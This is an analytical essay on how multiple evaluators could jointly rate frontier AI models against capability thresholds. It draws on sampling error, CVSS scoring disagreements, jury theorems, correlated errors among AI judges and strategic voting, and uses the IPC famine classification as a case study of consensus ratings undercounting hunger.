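Suppose two evaluators each test a model ten times, the model's true success rate is 10%, and a single success is enough to rate it as over the threshold. They will give different ratings about 45% of the time, although they use the same model, test, budget and threshold, and neither makes a mistake. With thirty runs each, they would disagree about 8% of the time. With ten runs each and a true success rate of 30%, they would disagree about 5% of the time, because each would almost certainly see at least one success.

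A stricter rule changes which models evaluators disagree about. If the threshold is success in at least half of ten runs, the evaluators will almost always agree about a model that succeeds 80% of the time, but will disagree nearly half the time about one that succeeds 50% of the time. Chance causes the most disagreement about models close to the threshold, which most need a reliable rating.

More runs do not help when the evaluators are measuring different things. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If one evaluator used the small budget and the other the large one, with ten runs each, there would be a 59% chance that only one of them would see the model succeed. If the threshold were a 20% success rate, extra runs would make them more confident in opposite ratings.

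Mythos Preview's two reported results on The Last Ones may differ only by chance. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10. The limit was 100 million tokens both times, so a larger budget doesn't explain the change. Two sets of ten runs by the same model would differ by three or more successes about one time in four.

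But AISI's later results came from a newer checkpoint, a version of Mythos Preview saved later in its development, so it had not tested the same model twice. The newer version also completed AISI's second simulated attack, on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never completed it. The ten runs on The Last Ones could not establish an improvement on their own, but together with the industrial control result they make chance an unlikely explanation.

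The two versions also confused the public debate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that the early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was far ahead. Some people who said the two companies' models were equally capable relied on results from the early version. Others compared scores on benchmarks so easy for both models that the difference hardly showed.

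When several parties jointly rate a model before release, the developer may keep training it while outsiders test it. An evaluator who finishes early can then end up with an accurate rating of a version that nobody will use. The name "Mythos Preview" was too vague for evaluators to be sure they were discussing the same version.

### A shared scale, but different ratings

Even if evaluators agreed on the model version, code, prompts, budget, number of runs and grading, they could still interpret the threshold differently, as Anthropic and METR did over automated research. Nobody has measured how often this happens with AI thresholds. The closest evidence comes from software security, where thousands of organisations rate flaws on one published scale.

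The scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS. Its users answer eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and whether the victim has to do anything. Each question has two to four permitted answers. A fixed formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which is then assigned to a band such as High (7.0 to 8.9) or Critical (9.0 or more). Under the official specification, the score should not depend on who does the scoring.

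In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS professionally to rate common kinds of security flaw. Participants gave inconsistent answers to three of the eight questions: how an attacker reaches the flaw, whether another person has to take part, and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

One such answer can be enough to change the rating. In cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a web page, and the code runs in a visitor's browser. For a typical flaw of this kind, the formula gives 6.1 (Medium) if opening the page counts as the victim taking part, and 7.2 (High) if it does not.

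Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave a different severity rating from their first. Each person rated several flaws, so the chance of changing any one rating may have been lower than 68%. If everyone rated four flaws and a single change was enough to count, a 25% chance of changing each rating would produce that figure. Still, different interests or different evidence can't explain the changes, because these people were disagreeing with their own earlier ratings.

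A CVSS rating takes about five minutes. Wunder and colleagues found that errors had more to do with the questions than with a participant's experience or knowledge of the documentation, even though 30% of participants had never read it. Most participants considered CVSS inconsistent (85%), but most also found it useful (80%).

Evaluators of AI models spend far more than five minutes on each rating, and they can discuss difficult cases before they publish. That should reduce careless errors, but it is less likely to resolve disagreements about what the wording means. CVSS users disagreed about whether a victim had to take part, even though they had only two answers to choose from. Evaluators applying a threshold such as "significantly help" don't have a fixed set of answers.

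## When does combining several judgements make a rating more accurate?

Three evaluators who each rate 80% of models correctly will get about 90% right by majority vote if their mistakes are independent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the second and third evaluators improve accuracy much less. If all three must agree before a model counts as above a threshold, they can be less accurate than one evaluator alone.

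### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. It concerns a group that votes by majority on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet's theorem rests on two conditions, which *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out formally:

- Competence: every member has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half.
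- Independence: whether one member is right has no bearing on how likely the others are to be right.

If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, and the more tosses there are, the less likely it is that most of them go wrong. When each member is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three, 94.2% in a group of five, and 98.8% in a group of eleven.

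A useful panel needs members who are right more often than not about models that have crossed a threshold, and also about models that have not. An evaluator can have high overall accuracy without meeting this condition. If only 20% of models have crossed, an evaluator who rated every model below the threshold would be right 80% of the time. Three such evaluators would always agree, but they would miss every model that had crossed.

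Evaluators could fail that test if their computing budget were too small, as a low token cap would have made them do in AISI's simulated corporate attack. If tight budgets left each evaluator with a 40% chance of recognising that a model had crossed a threshold, a majority of three would recognise 35% of crossings, and a majority of eleven would recognise only 25%.

Weak evaluators can also outvote a strong one. If one evaluator is right 95% of the time and two others 70%, the majority is right about 89% of the time, so the panel would do better to let the strongest member decide. But people have to know who that is, which is hard to establish when events rarely show whether a rating was right. As a compromise, *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting research, suggests a small crowd whose members all have some minimum level of expertise.

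### Majority, unanimity or "any one is enough"

Condorcet's theorem gives equal weight to misses and false alarms, but their consequences can be very different for a capability threshold. A miss leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, while a false alarm puts unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one.

The table shows how a hypothetical panel of three independent evaluators performs under each decision rule, with the average loss per model. Each evaluator catches 80% of the models that have crossed the threshold and raises a false alarm on 20% of those that have not. In this example, 20% of models have crossed, and each false alarm counts as a loss of 1.

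| Rule for rating a model above | True crossings caught | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator alone | 80% | 20% | 0.56 | 1.36 |
| Majority | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| All three must agree | 51.2% | 0.8% | 0.98 | 2.93 |
| Any one is enough | 99.2% | 48.8% | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Unanimity catches only 0.8³ = 51.2% of crossings because a single mistaken evaluator can block the rating. "Any one is enough" misses a crossing only when all three evaluators miss it, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, but any one of them can raise a false alarm. The majority's figure in the fourth column is 0.2 × 0.104 × 10 for misses plus 0.8 × 0.104 × 1 for false alarms, or about 0.29.

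The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as the odds after testing illustrate. Before any tests, the odds that a model has crossed the threshold are 1 to 4. An evaluator has an 80% chance of reporting "above" for a model that has crossed and a 20% chance for one that has not, so each "above" multiplies the odds by four and each "below" divides them by four. Two "above" verdicts and one "below" make the odds even, while one "above" and two "below" make them 1 to 16.

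With these numbers, a single "above" should therefore be enough if a miss is more than 16 times as bad as a false alarm. The panel should require two if a miss is between 1 and 16 times as bad, and all three only if a miss is less bad than a false alarm. Few people would accept that a miss is less bad for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Requiring all three does worse than relying on one evaluator once a miss is about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

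Those conclusions depend on what share of models have crossed the threshold. If only 1% had, false alarms would far outnumber true crossings, and requiring unanimity would do the least harm overall, even if a miss were ten times as bad as a false alarm. Evaluators who agree on how bad each kind of error is could therefore support different rules because they disagree about how often models cross.

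A call for "consensus" is incomplete unless it also sets a default, the rating that applies while the evaluators disagree. When a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, a panel of three that rates a model below the threshold until all three agree that it is above has an average loss of 0.98. If the panel instead rates the model above until all three agree that it is below, the average loss on the same evidence falls to 0.41. This second version is the "any one is enough" rule, since a single objection keeps the safeguards on. A precautionary rating makes "above" the default, whereas consensus bodies in other fields have tended towards low judgements.

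### Combining estimates and grades

A vote doesn't record how close each evaluator thought the decision was. Evaluators can keep that information by averaging their estimates, and *Forecasting* describes the simple average as surprisingly robust. Averaging improves accuracy through "bracketing", which means that the truth lies between two estimates.

When two estimates are averaged, the error of the result is never larger than the average of their two errors, and it is smaller whenever one estimate is too high and the other too low. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate by 22 percentage points, and two evaluators estimate 10 and 30 points. Their errors are 12 and 8, but the average of their estimates, 20, is off by only 2. If they had estimated 10 and 14, their errors would still be 12 and 8, but both estimates would be too low. Their average, 12, would be off by 10, which is also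 the average of their errors.

On a scale with several levels, a group can use the median, which is the middle rating when all the members' ratings are put in order. *Jury Theorems* credits Morreau (2021) with the result that larger groups are more reliable if each member's bias is smaller than the member's chance of being exactly right. Bias here means the gap between the chance of rating too high and the chance of rating too low.

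That condition is hard to meet at the top of a scale. Nobody can overrate a model that belongs at the highest level, so every error is an underestimate. If each evaluator has a 45% chance of recognising a truly Critical model, the median will usually be too low, and a larger panel will be wrong more often than a smaller one.

### What shared errors do

AI evaluators are unlikely to meet Condorcet's independence condition, even if they never speak to one another. People who vote in secret can still make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence or were taught the same methods. *Jury Theorems* gives the example of doctors who each run their own virus test on the same patient. If something in the patient's physiology makes the tests unreliable, all the doctors can be wrong together.

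Evaluators of AI models probably share several sources of error. They use the same public benchmarks, so contamination of the kind OpenAI feared in ExploitBench could mislead several of them at once. Outside evaluators may all receive the same early version of a model, with the same limits on what they can see. Those who depend on the same funders, or on the same developer for access, may also share reasons to avoid certain conclusions.

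Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones. If the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of r, then n judgements are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judgements. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Independent errors partly cancel, so the variance of the average falls to 1/n of a single judgement's variance. Correlated errors cancel less, which leaves the variance 1 + (n − 1)r times as large. Three evaluators with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 3/2 = 1.5 independent ones. However many more join, the total stays below 1/r, which in this case is two.

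No published study appears to have measured this correlation for the organisations that test frontier models. Researchers have measured it for AI judges, language models that grade text or choose between answers:

| Study | AI judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
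| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on less than one item in the whole test. All nine were right on only 29% of the items, so they were wrong on about 15% of the items where they were either all right or all wrong.

Choosing different kinds of judge helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, pairs of judges from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for pairs from different families. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed did not eliminate shared errors. *RoPoLL* (2026), which drew on a pool of 13 judges, found that the gains from adding judges levelled off at about three.

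Combining judgements can still help when the judges' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE*, the 21 judges did better together than any one of them alone. The figures may not carry over to institutes with their own staff and laboratories, whose errors could be either more or less correlated. The figures apply most directly where evaluators have AI models grade transcripts, as the institutes partly did in their joint exercises.

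Shared errors change the results of the worked example. Suppose a common cause gives the three evaluators the same verdict on half of all models, and they judge the other half independently. The correlation between any two evaluators is then 0.5, and all three miss a true crossing 10.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% when they were fully independent. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss rises from 0.29 to 0.43 under majority rule and from 0.41 to 0.48 under "any one is enough". It falls from 0.98 to 0.77 under unanimity, because three evaluators who often give the same verdict behave more like one.

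Adding more evaluators cannot make up for misleading evidence that they all share. If a common test points to the wrong rating for one model in ten, a thousand competent people reading its results will misrate most of those models. A third evaluator therefore improves a joint rating more by running a different test than by reading the same report, because a new test adds evidence rather than only another interpretation.

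### Why an honest evaluator might vote against its own evidence

The calculations so far assume that evaluators report what they find. Under a unanimity rule, they may have a reason not to, even if they all want the correct rating. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed this for juries.

Suppose a model is rated "above" the threshold only if all three evaluators agree, and missing a model that has crossed it is ten times as bad as a false alarm. One evaluator's test comes out "below". Its vote matters only if the other two vote "above", because otherwise the model is rated "below" regardless. If the other two do vote "above" and are honest, two tests came out "above" and one "below", so the odds that the model has crossed the threshold are even. Because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm, the evaluator should ignore its own test and vote "above".

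The evaluators can't all do this every time, because their votes would then carry no information. At equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, an evaluator in this example who gets a "below" result votes "above" about two thirds of the time. The panel then misses 18% of true crossings and raises a false alarm on 40% of other models, while a majority vote would keep both error rates at about 10%. The average loss is 0.69, which is lower than with honest unanimity (0.98) but higher than with one evaluator alone (0.56).

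That matches Feddersen and Pesendorfer's general finding that unanimity can produce a high probability of both kinds of error. They also found that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

A majority rule doesn't create the same incentive to misreport here. An evaluator's vote matters only when the other two disagree, so their verdicts cancel out and its own result should decide. If a miss is thirty times as bad as a false alarm, honest voting is stable under "any one is enough". In both cases, the rule that leads to the least harm from errors also gives evaluators no reason to misreport.

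People do vote this way, at least in the laboratory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) gave groups of three or six a task resembling a jury's decision. Under a unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. The theory explained individual votes well but the groups' decisions less well.

Evaluators who publish results under their own names have reasons to vote honestly that anonymous participants lack. Voters may also want to say what they believe, and in a large group that wish easily outweighs the tiny chance of deciding the outcome. But on a panel of three with a unanimity rule, the third evaluator's vote decides the rating for 16% of models if the other two vote honestly.

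### When talking first repairs unanimity

Real juries can talk before they vote, and they can fail to reach a verdict. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added each feature to the model separately. With either one, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

If three evaluators show one another their results before voting, and agree that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, they all want to rate the model "above" when at least two of the results are "above". An evaluator with the one contrary result then votes with the others, so the panel's loss is 0.29, the same as under majority rule, even though its rule formally requires unanimity.

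This works because the evaluators agree about how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a developer thinks a false alarm is worse than a miss, because it would delay a profitable release. The developer would rate the model "above" only if all three results were "above", while a government institute would do so with two. If exactly two are "above", they disagree about the rating even after sharing every result honestly. If one of those two results is the developer's own, the developer can get the rating it prefers by misreporting that result as "below".

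In the classical model, committee members will not all share their information truthfully if they might still disagree after hearing everything. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) attribute this result to Coughlan in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*. Their own model accounts for how consistent the pieces of information are with one another. In this model, full sharing followed by honest voting is possible in many cases, even when members might end up in conflict.

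Feddersen said in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". The case for requiring unanimity in a joint rating is therefore strongest when the parties already weigh misses and false alarms alike, and weakest when one of them has a product to release.

### When the parts and the whole disagree

Many thresholds have more than one part. Anthropic's lower biological threshold requires that a model could help novices both to make a weapon and to deploy it. Suppose the three parties rating Heron, the hypothetical model, judge each part separately:

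| | Helps novices make the weapon? | Helps them deploy it? | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | No | No |
| Government institute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent evaluator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority accepts that Heron meets both parts of the threshold but denies that Heron meets the threshold, even though each party's own judgements are consistent. Legal scholars had noticed the same problem in courts with several judges. The judges might find by majority that a contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, but also that the defendant was not liable. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) called the general problem the discursive dilemma.

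They proved that changing the size of the majority can't solve it. No method of combining yes-or-no judgements on connected questions can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of views that members might hold, as long as each member is consistent.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It treats every question in the same way.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of answers, including whatever follows from them.

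A group has to give up at least one of these conditions. It can let one party decide when the answers conflict, which gives that party extra weight, or it can leave some questions unanswered. Its members can also talk until their views are close enough for majority voting to work. They don't need to agree fully. It is enough if they can be lined up in one order so that, on every question, everyone who answers "yes" stands at one end.

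The remaining option is to decide some questions first and let them settle the others. The panel could, for instance, vote on the parts and derive the rating from the results, which would put Heron above the threshold. According to *Jury Theorems*, whether this is more accurate than voting on the rating itself depends roughly on whether members judge the parts or the rating better. If each evaluator is independently right 80% of the time about each part, voting on the parts catches 80% of true crossings, compared with 70% for voting on the rating. For a model that meets only one part, voting on the parts raises a false alarm 9% of the time, compared with 7% for voting on the rating. When missing a true crossing would do serious harm, voting on the parts looks better.

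The effect reverses when a model can reach a threshold by meeting either of two conditions. Anthropic's threshold for automated research, for example, is met if the model replaces the research staff or doubles the pace of progress. Suppose one evaluator thinks a model has met only the first condition, another thinks it has met only the second, and a third thinks it has met neither. Two of the three rate the model above the threshold, but two of the three also reject each condition, so voting on the conditions separately puts the model below. The parties need to choose a method for each threshold before they see the results, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can choose the rating.

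### What discussion adds and destroys

Discussion lets evaluators share evidence and catch one another's mistakes, which should make each of them more accurate. But it also gives them more sources in common, so their remaining errors are more alike. Bad evidence can spread as easily as good evidence, and evaluators may defer to a confident colleague who is wrong.

Discussion can make each evaluator more accurate, but it can also make their judgements more correlated. Three independent evaluators who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If discussion raises the correlation between their judgements to 0.5, each evaluator must be right just over 85% of the time for the majority to be as reliable as before. If discussion also raised each evaluator's accuracy to 90%, the majority would be right 93.6% of the time, so the gain in accuracy would outweigh the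 loss of independence.

Seeing other people's answers can do harm even if nobody shares evidence. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites 2011 work by Lorenz, Rauhut, Schweitzer and Helbing, which found that when group members can see one another's predictions, the predictions become more alike and the group's combined answer can get worse. An evaluator that learns two others have rated a model "below" might be tempted to treat its own contrary result as a mistake.

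Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to keep the benefits of discussion while limiting this pressure. Panel members first write down their estimates and reasons separately. A coordinator then circulates a summary without names, and members revise their answers, often over several rounds. The group's final answer is usually an average or a median.

Anonymity makes it harder for members to defer to a famous institute or a powerful developer. It doesn't stop them from moving their estimates towards the middle once they see the group's numbers, so exchanging reasons matters at least as much as exchanging estimates. It also can't make the first-round estimates independent if every member began with the same faulty benchmark. Anonymity is hard to maintain when only three evaluators take part and each is known for a particular kind of test.

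The 2024 arithmetic exercise shows the value of judging separately before talking. Because the three institutes ran their own code first, Singapore's lower score gave them a reason to look for a fault. If all three had started from Singapore's program, they could have agreed on a score more than six points too low without seeing any discrepancy.

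## Does agreement among many agencies make a classification more credible?

Agreement among many agencies makes a rating easier to act on, but people may still doubt it, and the agreed rating may be too low. The best evidence comes from famine prevention, where about twenty organisations, including UN agencies, charities and regional intergovernmental bodies, jointly rate the severity of hunger area by area under the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). Donors and aid agencies use the ratings to direct more than six billion dollars of aid a year. The IPC has issued thousands of ratings, so researchers can compare them with the evidence behind them, whereas AI evaluators have issued far too few for such a comparison.

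### From conflicting surveys to one phase

The IPC began in Somalia in 2004. Before then, several agencies and governments would assess the same country at the same time and reach different conclusions. The confusion slowed the humanitarian response, according to *Inside the black box*, a study of how consistent the IPC's ratings are.

The IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) gives two reasons for deciding by consensus. First, analysts need expertise in several fields, such as nutrition, markets and farming, and knowledge of the area. Second, organisations that took part in a rating are more likely to accept it and act on it together, though this would be true even if the rating were wrong.

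In each country, a working group rates areas, often the size of a district. Its members come from government, UN agencies, charities and universities. A government official chairs the group where feasible, with a co-chair from one of the IPC's partner organisations.

The scale runs from phase 1 (minimal) through phase 2 (stressed), phase 3 (crisis) and phase 4 (emergency) to phase 5 (famine). The group first agrees on the share of people in each phase. It then gives the area the highest phase for which at least 20% of people are in that phase or a worse one. If 10% of people are in phase 5, 10% in phase 4 and the rest lower, the area is in phase 4. A move from phase 2 to phase 3 signals that an area needs urgent help, so it matters whether the share of people in phase 3 or worse reaches 20%.

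Agreeing on the shares is the hard part, because nobody can measure food insecurity directly. Surveyors ask what households eat, how often they go without food, whether they skip meals and whether they have sold things they need to earn a living. The manual gives cut-offs for converting the answers into phases, but the indicators often point to different phases.

Suppose four indicators for a district put 12%, 18%, 30% and 40% of people in phase 3 or worse. The average is 25%, which would make the district a crisis area. But one member of the group points out that the 40% comes from a measure of dietary variety, and that people there eat a monotonous diet even in good years. Without that indicator, the average is 20%, exactly the crisis threshold. Another member says that food prices have risen since the survey, and a third expects a good harvest. The group has no formula for weighing these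 points. It might settle on 15%, which would put the district in phase 2.

A facilitator leads the discussion, and the manual recommends that members review the provisional ratings before finalising them. Consensus does not require unanimity. The group can record a dissenting organisation's view and pass it on to decision-makers, although such cases are rare.

*Inside the black box* examined 1,849 ratings and found that the vast majority followed the manual, but the manual allowed a wide range of ratings for the same set of indicators. Working groups in different places weighted the indicators differently, and there was some evidence that groups in the same place changed the weights over time. The IPC's criteria are far more detailed than a phrase such as "significantly help", yet they leave much of the rating to judgement.

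### An undercount of about one in five

In 2021 the IPC asked outside researchers to evaluate it, according to the University of Illinois' *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*. Michelson and colleagues published the main results in *Nature Food* in December 2025, in *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger*.

The researchers first interviewed 21 people who help run the IPC, take part in it or use its ratings. A common worry was that working groups exaggerate. One donor said members had an incentive to inflate the number of people in crisis, because that would attract funding to their country. A former working group member thought the groups probably overestimated the numbers. Interviewees described the process as "closed-door" and a "black box". None worried that the IPC was too cautious about phases 3 and 4.

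Michelson and colleagues looked for "bunching" around the 20% line in 9,394 ratings from 33 countries, made between 2017 and 2023. Unusually many areas should fall at or just above the line if groups were inflating their figures to attract aid, and just below it if they were holding back.

They sorted the areas by the share of people in phase 3 or worse, to the nearest 5%, and fitted a smooth curve to the number of areas at each percentage. They left out the percentages near the line, one at a time, to limit how much any distortion there could shape the curve. The curve estimates how many areas would appear at each percentage if the 20% line did not exist. They then compared that estimate with the actual number:

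| Share of people rated in phase 3 or worse | Actual number of areas, compared with the curve |
|---|---|
| 15% | 46% more |
| 20% | 3% fewer (not statistically significant) |
| 25% | 15% fewer |
| 30% | 19% fewer |

The excess at 15% was about as large as the three shortfalls combined, as one would expect if groups had moved areas from above the line to below it.

The authors' manuscript goes further and says that 46% of the locations in phase 2 should probably be in phase 3 or higher. The test does not support that. An excess of 46% means that 146 areas were rated at 15% for every 100 the curve predicted, so the excess is 46 of every 146 areas with that rating, or about 32%. The test gives no estimate for areas rated at 5% or 10%, which are also below the line.

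The researchers estimated the total undercount from a smaller set of 1,849 ratings from 15 countries, for which they had the underlying indicators. For each area, they averaged the indicators' estimates of the share of people in phase 3 or worse, and compared that average with the group's figure. In the hypothetical district, they would have compared 25% with 15%.

Across all these areas, the working groups put 226.9 million people in phase 3 or worse, while the averages implied 293.1 million. The University of Illinois gives the same totals in its announcement of the published paper. The difference of 66.2 million is 23% of the higher figure. The percentage is more informative than the difference itself, because the totals count people again each time a group reassessed their area.

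In 14 of the 15 countries, the groups' figures were below the average more often than above it. The researchers roughly estimated that bunching at the 20% line explained only about 6.5% of the undercount. When they used the most severe indicator for each area instead of the average, the total rose to 488.2 million, more than twice the groups' figure. They treat that total as an upper limit because a single indicator can overstate a crisis.

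### Is consensus the cause?

The undercount compares the groups' judgement with an average of the indicators, not with the true number of hungry people, which nobody knows. The IPC trains its analysts not to take a simple average, because an indicator can mean different things in different places. Eating wild food, for example, is normal in some areas and a sign of desperation in others.

Michelson and colleagues left out each indicator in turn to check whether one bad indicator had produced the result, which held. This makes it unlikely that a single indicator was misleading everywhere, but different indicators could still have been misleading in different places.

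The groups' estimates also fell further below the indicators' average when the indicators disagreed more. The researchers think this shows caution under uncertainty, but competent groups could produce the same pattern if faulty indicators tend to be too high. Suppose three indicators show 10%, 12% and 14% of people in crisis, and a faulty fourth shows 60%. The average is 24%, but a competent group would ignore the fourth and settle on about 12%.

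Faulty indicators are a less convincing explanation for the bunching, because there is no reason to expect survey errors to cluster at an administrative cutoff. The bunching is therefore better evidence that groups rate cautiously, though it accounts for far fewer people.

Neither test isolates the effect of consensus. All the ratings came from working groups, so the researchers could not compare them with ratings produced by a single agency or a majority vote from the same evidence. The same team's earlier report for the IPC, *Analyzing the Internal Consistency of IPC AFI and AMN Analyses*, defines the "impact of consensus" as the gap between the average of the indicators and the group's result. But an analyst working alone might also choose a rating below the average, out of caution or local knowledge. Bunching can also occur without a group decision. Economists have used the bunching method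 to study taxpayers, whose incomes can cluster just below a higher tax band.

Kathy Baylis, one of the researchers, thinks the groups worry about being accused of exaggeration. "When in doubt, they undercount," she said in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*. If she is right, the donors' suspicion helped push the ratings down. But the researchers did not observe the groups' discussions, so her explanation is a plausible guess. Groups may also have lowered some figures because they expected aid to arrive. The researchers could test that only in Afghanistan, where the evidence was weak.

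A working group could learn more about the cause of the undercount by having members write down their own figures before they meet, as in the first round of the Delphi method. The members' individual judgement would explain the undercount if those figures were already below the average of the indicators, and the discussion process would explain it if the figures fell during the meeting.

### Comparing consensus with a formula

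The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, belongs to the IPC but also has its own tool, the Consolidated Approach for Reporting Indicators of Food Security (CARI). A fixed formula puts each household into one of four classes, based on what it eats now and how well it could cope with future shocks. Analysts do not have to agree on how to weigh the evidence, because the formula sets the weights.

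Rose and Collins (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of the CARI and IPC Food Security Assessment Systems*, compared the two systems in 1,044 areas across 11 countries. The World Food Programme sponsored the study. On average, the IPC put 29% of people in phase 3 or worse, while CARI put 42% in its equivalent classes. The table shows the average for all the areas and for five of the countries:

| | IPC | CARI |
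|---|---|---|
| All 11 countries | 29% | 42% |
| Afghanistan | 38% | 70% |
| Pakistan | 26% | 58% |
| South Sudan | 55% | 72% |
| Guatemala | 22% | 23% |
| Zimbabwe | 26% | 17% |

CARI's figure was significantly higher than the IPC's in eight countries and significantly lower in Zimbabwe. The two systems' rankings of which areas were worst off had a moderate correlation of 0.58 overall, but no significant correlation in Ethiopia, Lesotho or the Central African Republic. Adding a fixed amount to every IPC figure would not reconcile the two.

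The higher percentages did not lead to more areas in crisis. The IPC put slightly more areas in phase 3 than CARI put in the matching class, perhaps because its threshold is lower. The IPC puts an area in a class when at least 20% of households are in that class or a worse one, while CARI requires 25%. A system's threshold can affect its classifications as much as how cautiously its members count.

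In a summary, the World Food Programme attributes the gap in percentages to the IPC's "conservative consensus process" rather than to CARI's choice of indicators. Rose and Collins tried different indicators in CARI, and this brought it no closer to the IPC overall. But the two systems share three indicators, and the World Food Programme collects much of the survey data that the IPC uses. If the shared indicators overstate hunger, both CARI and the average that Michelson and colleagues calculated will be too high. Together, the two studies are therefore much weaker evidence than two independent studies would be.

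In countries with an IPC process, the World Food Programme does not publish its CARI results, to avoid confusing people with two sets of figures. This helps the agencies present a united view, but outsiders lose a simple check on the joint rating. The agreement also looks stronger than it would if one of the largest members published its own, higher figure.

### When a government rejects the process

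A working group that includes every important party will include some with a strong interest in the result. Governments often host the groups, and a famine in their territory can embarrass them. Rose and Collins's interviewees described government interference, manipulated data and restricted access in northern Yemen. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* quotes a letter in which famine researchers warn that systems relying on hard-to-obtain data in war zones risk "systematic under-recognition". A rating can therefore be too low even if the working group weighs its evidence correctly.

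In December 2024, Sudan's government suspended its participation in the IPC and accused the system of issuing unreliable reports. Just afterward, the IPC announced that famine had spread to more of the country, a finding that its famine review committee had examined. Other members could still assemble and endorse the evidence, so one party's departure could not block the rating. But aid agencies needed the government's cooperation to reach hungry people, and the IPC could no longer present the rating as one that the government had helped to make.

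### Which sources of credibility would carry over to AI?

The IPC cannot easily earn trust by being proved right because, as Michelson pointed out, a correct warning that brings enough aid prevents the predicted hunger. Ratings of AI models have the same problem. When a developer restricts access to a model that might help someone make a weapon, nobody finds out whether the model would have done so. People therefore have to judge a rating largely by who made it and how.

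Broad membership has helped the IPC give donors one assessment in place of several conflicting ones, and in 2021 the G7 governments called the IPC the "gold standard". But agreement did not reassure donors who suspected inflated ratings, because they thought the organisations involved would all benefit from more aid. Having members with different interests should therefore matter more than having many members. If three AI developers agreed that a rival's model was below a threshold, outsiders could suspect each of them of wanting lenient ratings for its own models. A government institute that sells no models would add more credibility than a fourth developer.

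Published criteria would also carry over to AI, if they were specific. Outsiders could test for bunching only because the IPC publishes both a numerical threshold and the figures for each area. Michelson and colleagues found no undercount for phase 4 and above, where they considered the guidance more straightforward. Clearer rules may have helped, but there were also fewer indicators that could conflict, because some have no cut-off for phase 4.

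People can dispute a classification even when its threshold is precise. The IPC's conditions for famine include a death rate above 2 per 10,000 people per day. *Anatomy of a famine* reports that a 2017 survey in South Sudan initially put the rate, excluding violent deaths, at 2.03. The final report gave 1.89, after the analysts extended the period the survey covered from 107 to 126 days. AI evaluators would face similar choices about token budgets and the number of runs, so they would need to make them before seeing the results.

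The bunching test would not work for AI capability ratings, because it needs thousands of ratings and developers release only a handful of leading models a year. Evaluators could instead compare their joint rating with one produced by a formula. They could agree in advance on a rule that turns test scores into a provisional rating, publish that rating beside the joint one and explain any difference. Michelson and colleagues recommend something similar for the IPC, where working groups could explain any substantial difference between their figures and the indicators.

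The IPC does not meet its own standard of openness. Its manual calls the analyses "fully transparent" and says anyone should be able to see the underlying data, but the groups meet in private, and Michelson and colleagues did not have permission to publish the indicators, which belong to the countries. AI evaluators have better reasons for secrecy, since the details of a biological test could help an attacker. They could still publish each party's separate rating and a summary of its reasons. That would show the public how much the parties disagreed before they settled on one rating.

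Independence would be the hardest to achieve. A government can keep surveyors out of a region, but aid workers, refugees and market prices still provide some evidence. A developer has much tighter control over an unreleased model. If the developer withdrew from a joint rating, as Sudan did, the other parties might have almost no evidence to rate the model on until its release.

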